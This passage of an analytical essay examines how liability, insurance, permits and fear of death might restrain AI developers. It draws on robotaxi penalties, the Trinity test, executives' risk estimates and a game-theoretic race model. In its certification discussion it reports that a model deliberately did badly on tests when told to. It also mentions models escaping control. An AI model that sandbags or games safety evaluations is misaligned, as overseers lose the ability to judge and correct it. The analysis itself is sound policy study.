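GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after putting more than $10 billion into Cruise. It attributed the decision to the time and money that expansion would take and an increasingly competitive market, rather than to the collision. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* notes that GM had invested another $850 million that June, eight months after the collision, and that Cruise was resuming operations when GM ended its funding. The collision probably contributed indirectly, because Cruise lost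 most of a year while its rivals kept driving.

### Waymo's freeway pause and its safety record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, lost part of its business in November 2026 over incidents that injured nobody. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

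It was the second such pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen drives into closed work zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but the cars kept entering construction zones. The threat of losing its permit gave Waymo a strong reason to fix the fault but did not get it fixed.

Waymo has a good safety record. The company says it has had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 270 million driverless miles than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The rates were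 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over nearly 50 million miles (Collision Repair Mag, *Autonomous Advancement*).

The outside study provides little evidence about freeways, because Waymo did not run driverless cars there during the study period, which ended in December 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash can injure fewer people. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, so data from its older miles is weaker evidence about its current cars.

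California did not excuse a specific, repeated fault in Waymo's cars, even though their average safety record was good. If the cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, this strictness puts passengers who go back to human drivers in more danger. Waymo could comply without shutting down, since it still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

### Why the penalties worked on the road

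Robotaxi accidents are easy to see and attribute. Cameras recorded the Cruise collision, and a video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car spread widely. Each car belonged to a known company, and officials could separate Cruise's part in the woman's injuries from the other driver's. By contrast, an intruder who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers may go unnoticed for months. Investigators may never learn which model the intruder used, especially if anybody can download it.

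The harm was also limited. A single robotaxi can hurt a handful of people, and its owner can afford to compensate them. An AI model runs in millions of places at once, so one flaw could do damage in all of them in the same week.

Finally, punishment came quickly because a driverless car needs a permit, so the DMV did not have to wait for a lawsuit or, in Waymo's case, an injury. AI developers in the United States need no general permit to release a model. The government can still act fast, as it seems to have done when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went off sale in June 2026, but it has no standing procedure like California's for driverless cars.

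Robotaxis therefore provide a stronger argument for permits than for lawsuits. Cruise's conduct also shows how much permits rely on honest reporting. Cruise owned the cameras, and officials saw the full video late. AI developers likewise hold most of the records of what their systems have done.

### How much of a disaster a company can pay for

Suppose releasing an AI model would earn its developer $50 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The developer is worth $1.75 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market. Suppose too that if the harm occurs, courts work perfectly and take everything the company has.

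| | Everyone together | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Loss if disaster happens | $10 trillion | $1.75 trillion at most |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $100 billion | $17.5 billion at most |
| Expected result | A loss of $50 billion | A gain of at least $32.5 billion |
| Chance of disaster at which the release stops paying | 0.5% | About 2.9% |

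If the chance of disaster is between 0.5% and 2.9%, the developer gains by releasing a model that leaves people as a whole worse off. A developer could do this without being callous or misjudging the danger. In the deployment inequality, *c*, the developer's own share of the damage, cannot exceed what the developer has to lose. If the harm were $100 trillion, the expected harm would be ten times as large, but the developer's expected loss would still be $17.5 billion.

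Even that overstates what victims could collect, because a company's market value is mostly a forecast of its profits, which would vanish after a disaster. The prospect of losing the $1.75 trillion may still deter shareholders. But the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had on hand at the end of September would cover about 1.5% of the harm in the example, and victims could not collect from shareholders' other savings, because the law limits shareholders' losses to what they invested.

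### The benefits that developers don't capture

The table surely understates the benefit of the release by counting only the developer's $50 billion. Customers usually gain more from a product than they pay for it, and other companies copy its best ideas. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in American business captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. At that rate, a release worth $50 billion to its developer would be worth about $2.3 trillion to everyone. An expected harm of $100 billion would then be well worth accepting, but a developer that had to pay for all of the harm would cancel the release.

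This is a serious objection to making developers pay for everything, but a weaker one to making them take more care, because a developer who holds a model back usually releases it later. Suppose the $2.3 trillion would arrive evenly over ten years, and three more months of testing would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The tests would save $50 billion in expected harm and cost about $57 billion in lost benefits, so they would not quite be worth it. But if customers could get four-fifths of those benefits from a rival's model in the meantime, the delay would cost only about $11 billion, and the tests would be well worth it.

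Nordhaus's figure also averages half a century of very different products, so it isn't a measurement of AI. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A developer that counts only its own gains and losses will take too much risk of harms it doesn't pay for and do too little to produce benefits it can't sell.

### Strict liability and punitive damages

In most American accident lawsuits, victims must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this rule is poorly suited to advanced AI. A developer might run every standard test, release a model that nobody knows how to make safe, and owe nothing when it fails.

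*Your AI Breaks It?*, by Weil, compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers. Under strict liability, people who blast rock or keep tigers owe compensation for the resulting injuries even if they were careful, because these activities are uncommon and remain dangerous despite precautions. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer would have to weigh the risk left after its precautions and might decide not to release the model.

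Strict liability makes it easier for victims to win, but they still can't collect more than the defendant can pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. The paper proposes making developers pay for those disasters in advance. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that a court can deal with, the court would add punitive damages for the much worse outcome the developer had risked.

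In the example above, the developer escapes $82.5 billion of the $100 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same release also has a 10% chance of causing a lesser accident that does $100 million in damage. If the court adds $825 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected costs rise by $82.5 billion, the amount it would otherwise escape. If the chance of the lesser accident is only 2%, the court would have to add more than $4 trillion, which is more than the developer is worth. The method therefore works only if lesser accidents are considerably more common than catastrophes.

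Such awards would also need a change in the law. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely satisfy the Constitution, and $825 billion in punitive damages would be 8,250 times compensation of $100 million. Weil's post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main defects of current law.

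In the comments on the same post, Weil also concedes that developers might work hard to eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little about the large ones. For example, a company could stop its model from giving bad medical advice without making it any less likely to escape control. Weil proposes setting damages according to how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. Judges and juries would then have to estimate that link, on which AI researchers disagree.

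Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that regulators have to know which precautions to demand, whereas a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for them itself. That is an advantage when the developer knows far more than the government. But the robotaxi cases suggest that stopping an activity quickly can matter more than making the right party pay for the harm.

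### Compulsory insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurance would make a developer pay before anything went wrong. An insurer covering the whole $10 trillion would have to charge at least $100 billion to break even, so a developer expecting to earn $50 billion would not go ahead. Weil's current framework, outlined in a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), includes compulsory insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities.

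Nobody can sell $10 trillion of cover, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, had a little over $700 billion in capital in 2025, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. Insurance can also weaken restraint, because a developer with full cover no longer fears the damage. To prevent this, the premium has to fall when the developer takes more care, so the insurer needs a way to measure how dangerous a model is.

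The nuclear power industry has dealt with this problem the longest. When the United States wanted private companies to build reactors in the 1950s, no insurer would cover the worst accidents, and manufacturers and utilities would not risk bankruptcy. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to buy the available private insurance, which was $60 million at the time. The government added up to $500 million, and the act capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

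The law has since moved most of the cost to the industry. Payments after an accident now come in two layers:

1. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. If that isn't enough, the owners of all the large American reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year each.

With roughly 95 reactors, the total is about $16 billion, which is the cap on liability. If damages exceed the cap, the law commits Congress only to consider what else to do for the victims. After a sufficiently serious release of radiation, operators also have to give up most of their usual legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

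The second layer gives each owner a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and share lessons. Fear of public anger and tougher regulation probably did more to create it than shared liability did. Still, shared liability is attractive for AI because there are only a few leading developers. If five of them each had to contribute $50 billion after a disaster caused by any one, they would have $250 billion at stake and a good reason to complain about a reckless rival. But AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, whereas power companies mostly serve separate regions and lose little by telling one another what went wrong.

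The cap makes the precedent less encouraging. By 2023, Japan's government expected the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost about 23 trillion yen, or roughly $160 billion, ten times what the American scheme could pay. Japan has no such cap, but the Japanese operator could not pay either, and the state took control of it in 2012. In the AI example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the developer's expected damages to $160 million, about a third of one percent of what it would earn. Congress adopted the cap to get reactors built, and a government eager to win an AI race could cap AI developers' liability too.

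### Penalties and insurance as of December 2026

No American or European law comes near the sums in these examples. In the United States, victims rely mainly on the ordinary accident law of each state. Courts are still deciding how it applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. New laws add the following:

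| Law | What a developer may owe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
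| EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

The two state laws punish a failure to publish safety plans or report incidents more than they punish harm. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 equals what Anthropic earned in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may do more to make incidents visible, since developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. That requirement addresses what went wrong at Cruise, though it still depends on the company to report honestly.

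At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of revenue, an EU fine of 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion. Avoiding that fine could easily justify paying for a better safety team, but it is only 4% of the $50 billion that the release in the example would earn.

The Product Liability Directive is closer to what Weil wants. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims need to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. But the directive covers individuals, not businesses, so a bank or power company could not use it to recover its losses from an AI-assisted attack. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made negligence claims over AI easier to bring, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

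Insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure to AI claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms, to exclude claims about generative AI from general business cover. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to add broad AI exclusions, and that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Specialist firms sell AI policies, but these cover ordinary failures, such as a customer service program giving wrong answers.

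Insurers mainly fear correlated claims. They can absorb one very large claim, but not thousands arriving on the same day because every customer used the same faulty model. Their reluctance to insure AI is some evidence that the risk is real. It also means that a law requiring insurance could effectively ban the release of the most capable models unless the government provided part of the cover, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1957.

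### Why payment would have to come before an extinction

No one could collect damages for extinction, because a lawsuit needs a victim or an heir to bring it, a court to hear it and a defendant to pay, and none of them would exist. The developer's executives would die too, which may frighten them, but no legislature can strengthen that deterrent. Liability for extinction therefore adds nothing to *c*, however severe the law is.

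Tan proposes that a developer set aside a large sum before releasing a very advanced system. The money would go into an account controlled by an independent custodian, or into a catastrophe bond, which holds capital in a separate legal entity and pays out if a defined event occurs. The developer would forfeit the money as soon as it released the system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed.

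The deposit can be much smaller if the developer loses it for releasing the model without a certificate, rather than for causing a disaster. In the example, the developer expects to gain at least $32.5 billion from the release. If it loses the deposit only when a disaster with a 1% chance of happening occurs, the deposit must exceed $3.25 trillion to deter it. If it is sure to lose the deposit for an uncertified release, a little over $32.5 billion is enough, and Anthropic could raise that. Tan's own equations multiply the deposit by the chance that the system is misaligned. Partly for that reason, they require a deposit of twice the loss that a global catastrophe would cause each competitor, which nobody could post.

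Tan admits that a developer might forfeit the deposit anyway if it expected total dominance in return. A deposit large enough to stop a $50 billion release would hardly slow a company that expected to control the world economy, or a state that expected to lose its independence if it came second.

The certificate would serve the same purpose as a California driving permit, but deciding whether to grant it would be harder. The DMV could watch Waymo's cars enter construction zones, order changes and check the cars again. A certifier would have to judge an AI system before its first serious failure, using tests that the system might recognise as tests. A model that can deliberately do badly on a test, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes could when told to, might also be able to pass a safety test it should fail.

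## The Trinity test and AI executives: risks that would kill the decision-makers too

Fear of dying might restrain AI developers where liability cannot. If a misaligned AI system could kill everyone, the people deciding whether to release it have a reason not to, even if no court would punish them and no enemy would retaliate. This is the main objection to premise 3. If the objection holds, AI developers have a stronger motive for restraint than Truman had in Korea, since he could have bombed Manchuria and survived.

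The one close precedent is the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, which Häggström (2025) points to in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. Some of the physicists who built the bomb had worried that it might set fire to the atmosphere.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 a group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study whether an atomic bomb was possible. Edward Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether the same heat might fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread around the world.

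Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took a train to see Arthur Compton, the head of the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the two men discussed whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere at Compton's holiday home in Michigan and decided that they needed experiments to rule it out. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, meanwhile made a rough calculation. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Bethe said he had found ignition "just incredibly unlikely" and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. But nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

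Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which takes enormous heat. Fusion would spread only if it released energy in each new region of air faster than that region lost it. Most of the loss occurs because hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays that escape through the surrounding air.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller calculated this balance in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. They defined a "safety factor" as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of energy production, so the fire goes out if the factor is above 1. Where they lacked data, they chose the more dangerous assumption, for instance by greatly overestimating how often colliding nuclei would fuse. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over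 100 billion degrees.

The test was safer than a margin of 1.6 makes it sound, because an atomic bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees. The fire would also have to start in a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, and heating that much air to 100 billion degrees would take more than a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion.

The three physicists still could not exclude some more complicated kind of burning, and they wrote that the lack of good experiments "makes further work on the subject highly desirable". LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, although Häggström presents its doubts as ones that the project overrode when it went ahead. The historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog mentions an unpublished 1943 report that he has not seen, so it is unclear how complete the argument was by July 1945.

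Confidence varied among the people at the test site. Bethe said his only worry was whether the bomb would work. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world, which annoyed General Groves, the project's military head, until he decided the joke had calmed people's nerves. James Conant, a senior science administrator, saw a much longer flash than he expected and thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. Three months later, Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the doubt about Trinity to make the hydrogen bomb look safer.

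Physicists kept checking the analysis. At Teller's request, another group redid it in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and reached essentially the same conclusion. Researchers at Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found them lower than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way. Even if the oceans held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen), igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

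### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the earth was more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower. He told her it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

Bethe rejected the figure. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* includes this reply alongside Buck's account. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to understand how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number, and notes that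 LA-602 contains no estimate of the risk. A historian interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* retells the figure as three in ten million instead of three in a million.

Kent's objection is convincing about the estimate, because a safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of two energy rates and can't be converted into odds. The only probability left is the chance that the physicists had made a mistake, which they couldn't calculate from their equations. Compton may still have had a limit in mind. He lived for three years after the article appeared and never disputed it. Wellerstein thinks that Bethe, tired of the subject by the 1970s, probably played down how much concern there had been.

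If Compton did set that limit, it was less strict than it sounds. AI Impacts multiplies three in a million by the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 and gets an expected 7,000 deaths, without counting future generations.

### Why the physicists could settle the question

The episode partly supports the objection to premise 3. No court, regulator or enemy made the physicists investigate. They took the danger seriously within days because it threatened everyone, including them, and they kept returning to it for decades.

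Compton and Oppenheimer kept working on the bomb while they tried to measure the risk, because they worried that Germany would build one first, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. Germany surrendered two months before Trinity, but the test still went ahead. By then most of the physicists thought ignition was impossible, so we don't know whether they would have given up the bomb over a risk of, say, 1%.

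The physicists could be that confident because the problem suited calculation. They already understood the forces between nuclei. They could assume the worst plausible value for each unknown and still get a reassuring answer. They could later measure the most important unknown in a laboratory. One analysis also covered every bomb of a given size.

AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction and no experience of anything more capable than all humans. If they assume the worst about a very capable system's goals, they will predict disaster, so pessimistic assumptions cannot provide reassurance as they did in LA-602. Each new model also raises the question again. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources, and called for further research. Häggström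 finds this passage eerily similar to the end of LA-602.

The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of superintelligent AI, according to Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025). This would at least force companies to write down their assumptions, but it would not give them a theory like the one the Trinity physicists had.

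### The risks that AI leaders state

Several leaders of AI companies have given a percentage chance of catastrophe. The figures below come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) and from *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | What the estimate covers |
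|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | About 20% | An AI catastrophe, not precisely defined |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |

Sam Altman of OpenAI declined in July 2026 to estimate the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, but said it probably would not kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Some employees are as worried as their leaders. That September, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, after a colleague resigned over similar concerns (CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026)).

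Nobody derived these numbers from a calculation. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has himself estimated 10–20%, says that anyone who offers such an estimate is "just making a wild guess". The numbers also cover different outcomes, and a rich executive might survive some of them, such as a collapse of civilisation.

Even so, the low end of Amodei's range is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with bridge-building, where engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

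Part of the gap arises because Compton's limit applied to a single test, while Amodei's range applies to a whole technology, which many companies will develop through many releases. If 50 major releases shared the risk equally and independently, a total of 10–25% would come to only 0.2–0.6% for each. An executive can sincerely believe the total risk is that high and still regard the next release as fairly safe. But the risks add up, and Häggström warns that at 2% a release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases.

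### Why they go on

Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so they cannot claim to be unaware of the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many in the industry accept the argument but don't expect to die. They cite a remark, made before OpenAI existed, that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They see no grief or horror in the remark and doubt that the speaker was imagining dead friends and children. This is guesswork about other people's minds, since frightened people also make jokes, and there was plenty of dark humour at Trinity.

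Explaining executives' choices by optimism about their own projects takes less guessing about their private thoughts. People who thought alignment was nearly hopeless did not found AI companies, so the founders are probably more hopeful than others who have studied it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that he believes "deeply in our ability to prevail" and calls the idea that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. He may be right, but nobody has yet aligned a superhuman system, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people would not trust a first-time bridge builder who put the chance of any trouble at 20%.

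People can also get used to a large risk. Anaesthesia once killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients, and the death rate barely changed for two decades because it was good by the standards of medicine. In the 1980s, anaesthetists adopted simple monitoring rules and cut the rate about a hundredfold. AI researchers who casually discuss a 10% or greater chance of doom may have grown used to the risk in the same way.

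Others think their own choice hardly matters. An engineer who leaves OpenAI gives up a very large salary and makes almost no difference to whether somebody builds the technology. Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He added that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. Fear of death does little to restrain someone who reasons this way, because they don't expect holding back to make them any safer.

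A more idealistic version is that somebody will build the technology and a rival would do it worse. Häggström traces much of the industry to this belief. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI later helped produce Anthropic and xAI. Each new company would have made the world a little safer if its founders were right about their rivals, but the founders can't all have been right, and each new company also added to the competition.

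Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent* that a company that feels forced to race should be begging world leaders to stop everyone. By that standard, Amodei has become more convincing. He said "We need to slow down" in a September 2026 interview (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026)), and announced Anthropic's six-week release delay in November.

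### How much risk a selfish person would accept

Leaders could also believe what they say and still think the gamble worthwhile. Carlsmith observes that people knowingly risk death for things they want. They do so when they climb mountains, smoke or drive to a party. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he might accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from AI if it answered humanity's greatest questions.

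In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) worked out how large a risk would be reasonable. In his simplest model, AI raises everybody's income by 10% a year while it is in use, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the income they have reached. They care about their own lives and incomes but not about future generations.

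Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of income. Jones puts that value at about 6 for Americans today. Since 10% divided by 1% is 10, people start using AI. As they get richer they have more to lose by dying, and an extra 10% of income means less to them, so at some point they stop. That point depends on how quickly extra income loses its value:

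| What each doubling of income adds to well-being | Years of AI use | Final income, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the doubling before | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% |
| A quarter as much as the doubling before | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 5 and people never switch AI on in any row. The results are therefore very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows. In the second row, even unlimited income would justify a one-off risk of only about 14%, because there is a limit to how much good money can do.

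Jones also considers what happens if AI lengthens life. People then accept much more risk, because they are risking their lives to gain more years of life. For someone who has a 1% chance of dying each year and values each future year 1% less than the one before, halving the yearly chance of death makes the rest of life a third more valuable. That person should accept an immediate risk of death of up to 25% in exchange, which is the top of Amodei's range.

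That calculation assumes the choice is now or never. Suppose instead that the immediate risk is 10% and that five years of further research would cut it to 8%. The same selfish person should wait, despite the chance of dying in the meantime. Fear of death therefore favours delay over a very wide range of estimates, provided nobody else goes ahead during those five years.

The model also assumes everyone is alike, but AI executives are already rich. By the same formulas, someone who spends 100 times as much as the average person should refuse the 1% yearly risk in all three rows, because another 10% of income would improve their life too little to justify it. Wanting more money to spend therefore doesn't explain well why billionaires keep developing AI. Better explanations are the desire for longer life, power and fame, and the belief that a rival will build it anyway.

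### North Korea and the need for belief

Yudkowsky and Soares think that leaders would refrain from building superintelligent AI if they understood the danger. Their example in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* is North Korea, which built nuclear weapons despite international opposition but has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody wins a nuclear war. A government that saw building superintelligent AI as suicide would have no more reason to do it than North Korea has to start a nuclear war.

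They concede that a reckless state might go ahead if its leaders saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, but they think the true odds are far worse. Amodei's estimate of the risk is 10–25%, at least double that 5%, and he has gone ahead. They therefore disagree with him mostly about the probability, and his conduct suggests that believing the risk is that high does not stop a developer for long.

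North Korea is a better example of deterrence than of self-restraint. Its leaders don't use their nuclear weapons because the United States would retaliate. They don't need a theory to believe this, because they have seen photographs of Hiroshima and know that American submarines are at sea. North Korea also accepted great danger to have the weapons at all, which is closer to what an AI developer does when it deploys a system.

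In the deployment inequality, the executive's own death makes *c* enormous, but *c* is multiplied by *q*, the executive's estimate of the chance that this particular system is misaligned. Fear of death will therefore stop a release only if the executive thinks this model may be lethal. A leader who considers attacking a nuclear power can expect a devastating reply within hours. To the physicists, the danger looked real in the summer of 1942 and negligible by the morning of the test. An AI executive has a model that passed its tests, dozens of earlier releases that killed nobody, and expert estimates of the overall risk that range from almost nothing to near certainty.

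## A game-theoretic model of the race: why a shared catastrophe may not deter

An executive who thinks a new AI model might kill everyone has a reason not to release it. That reason is weaker if a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, because the executive faces the same risk either way. Tan, a finance researcher, built a formal model around this point and used it to explain why nuclear powers held back and AI developers may not. In Tan's model, the threat of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone. But Tan gets this result by assuming that the rival will go ahead whatever happens, and researchers who relax that assumption reach different conclusions.

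### What the leader and the follower can expect

Two players, such as the United States and China, are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Tan describes their situation with five quantities:

- *V* is the value of the system if it is aligned.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if it is misaligned.
- *I* is what the leader spends to build and deploy it.
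- *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the follower. It is close to 0 if the winner takes everything.
- *π* is the probability that the system is aligned.

The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The follower avoids the cost of deployment but not the catastrophe, so the term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both lines. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

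(1 − 2*S*)*πV* − *I*

Leading is better than following once *V* passes the pre-emption threshold, *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). That threshold doesn't contain *D*, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect a player's choice if these are the only two options compared. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and notes that it also holds with more than two players.

The deployment inequality used earlier counts the developer's share of the damage, *c*, only as a risk of deploying. But if a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, the developer also risks *c* by waiting.

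Tan also assumes that safety research raises the chance of alignment, *π*, with diminishing returns. After *τ* years of research, *π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is the speed of learning. At *λ* = 0.4, the chance reaches 80% after four years and 90% after nearly six. A lone developer could wait for better odds, but a player who waits in a race is subject to whatever odds the rival accepts.

### A worked example

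Two more thresholds show what the race costs. The survival threshold is the value of *V* at which the leader's payoff rises above zero, so that deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys:

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

The social threshold is the value at which the two players' payoffs add up to more than zero. It counts *D* twice because both players suffer it:

(*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

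With *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *S* = 0, the thresholds are:

| Value of *V* above which… | *D* = 100 | *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading is better than following (pre-emption) | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Leading is better than nobody deploying (survival) | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| Deployment benefits the two players together (social) | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Suppose *V* is 30 and *D* is 100. The leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 20, so each player prefers to lead. Both would have been better off if neither had deployed, because they would have lost nothing. Tan calls the range of *V* between the pre-emption and survival thresholds, here 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region".

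If *D* is 1,000, the leader expects to lose 186 and the follower 200. Leading is still better by 14, exactly as before, but the suicide region now stretches from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore leaves the temptation to go first unchanged and makes it harmful over a much wider range. (Tan's printed condition for the region's existence contains an algebraic slip. When *S* is 0, the region exists whenever *D* is above zero and alignment is uncertain.)

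Tan writes that the loser of the race would lose its sovereignty, but this pressure is weaker in the equations. When *S* is 0, a follower dominated by an aligned AI gets a payoff of zero, the same as if nobody had built anything. If the follower's payoff were −*K* instead, the pre-emption threshold would fall by *K*. At *K* = 12.5, a player would deploy a system that was worth nothing to it, just to stop the other side from deploying one.

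### Believing that one's own system is safer

Developers seldom think that they are as reckless as their rivals. If a player gives its own system a better chance of being aligned than the rival's, leading has an extra benefit, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

*D*(*π*_self − *π*_rival)

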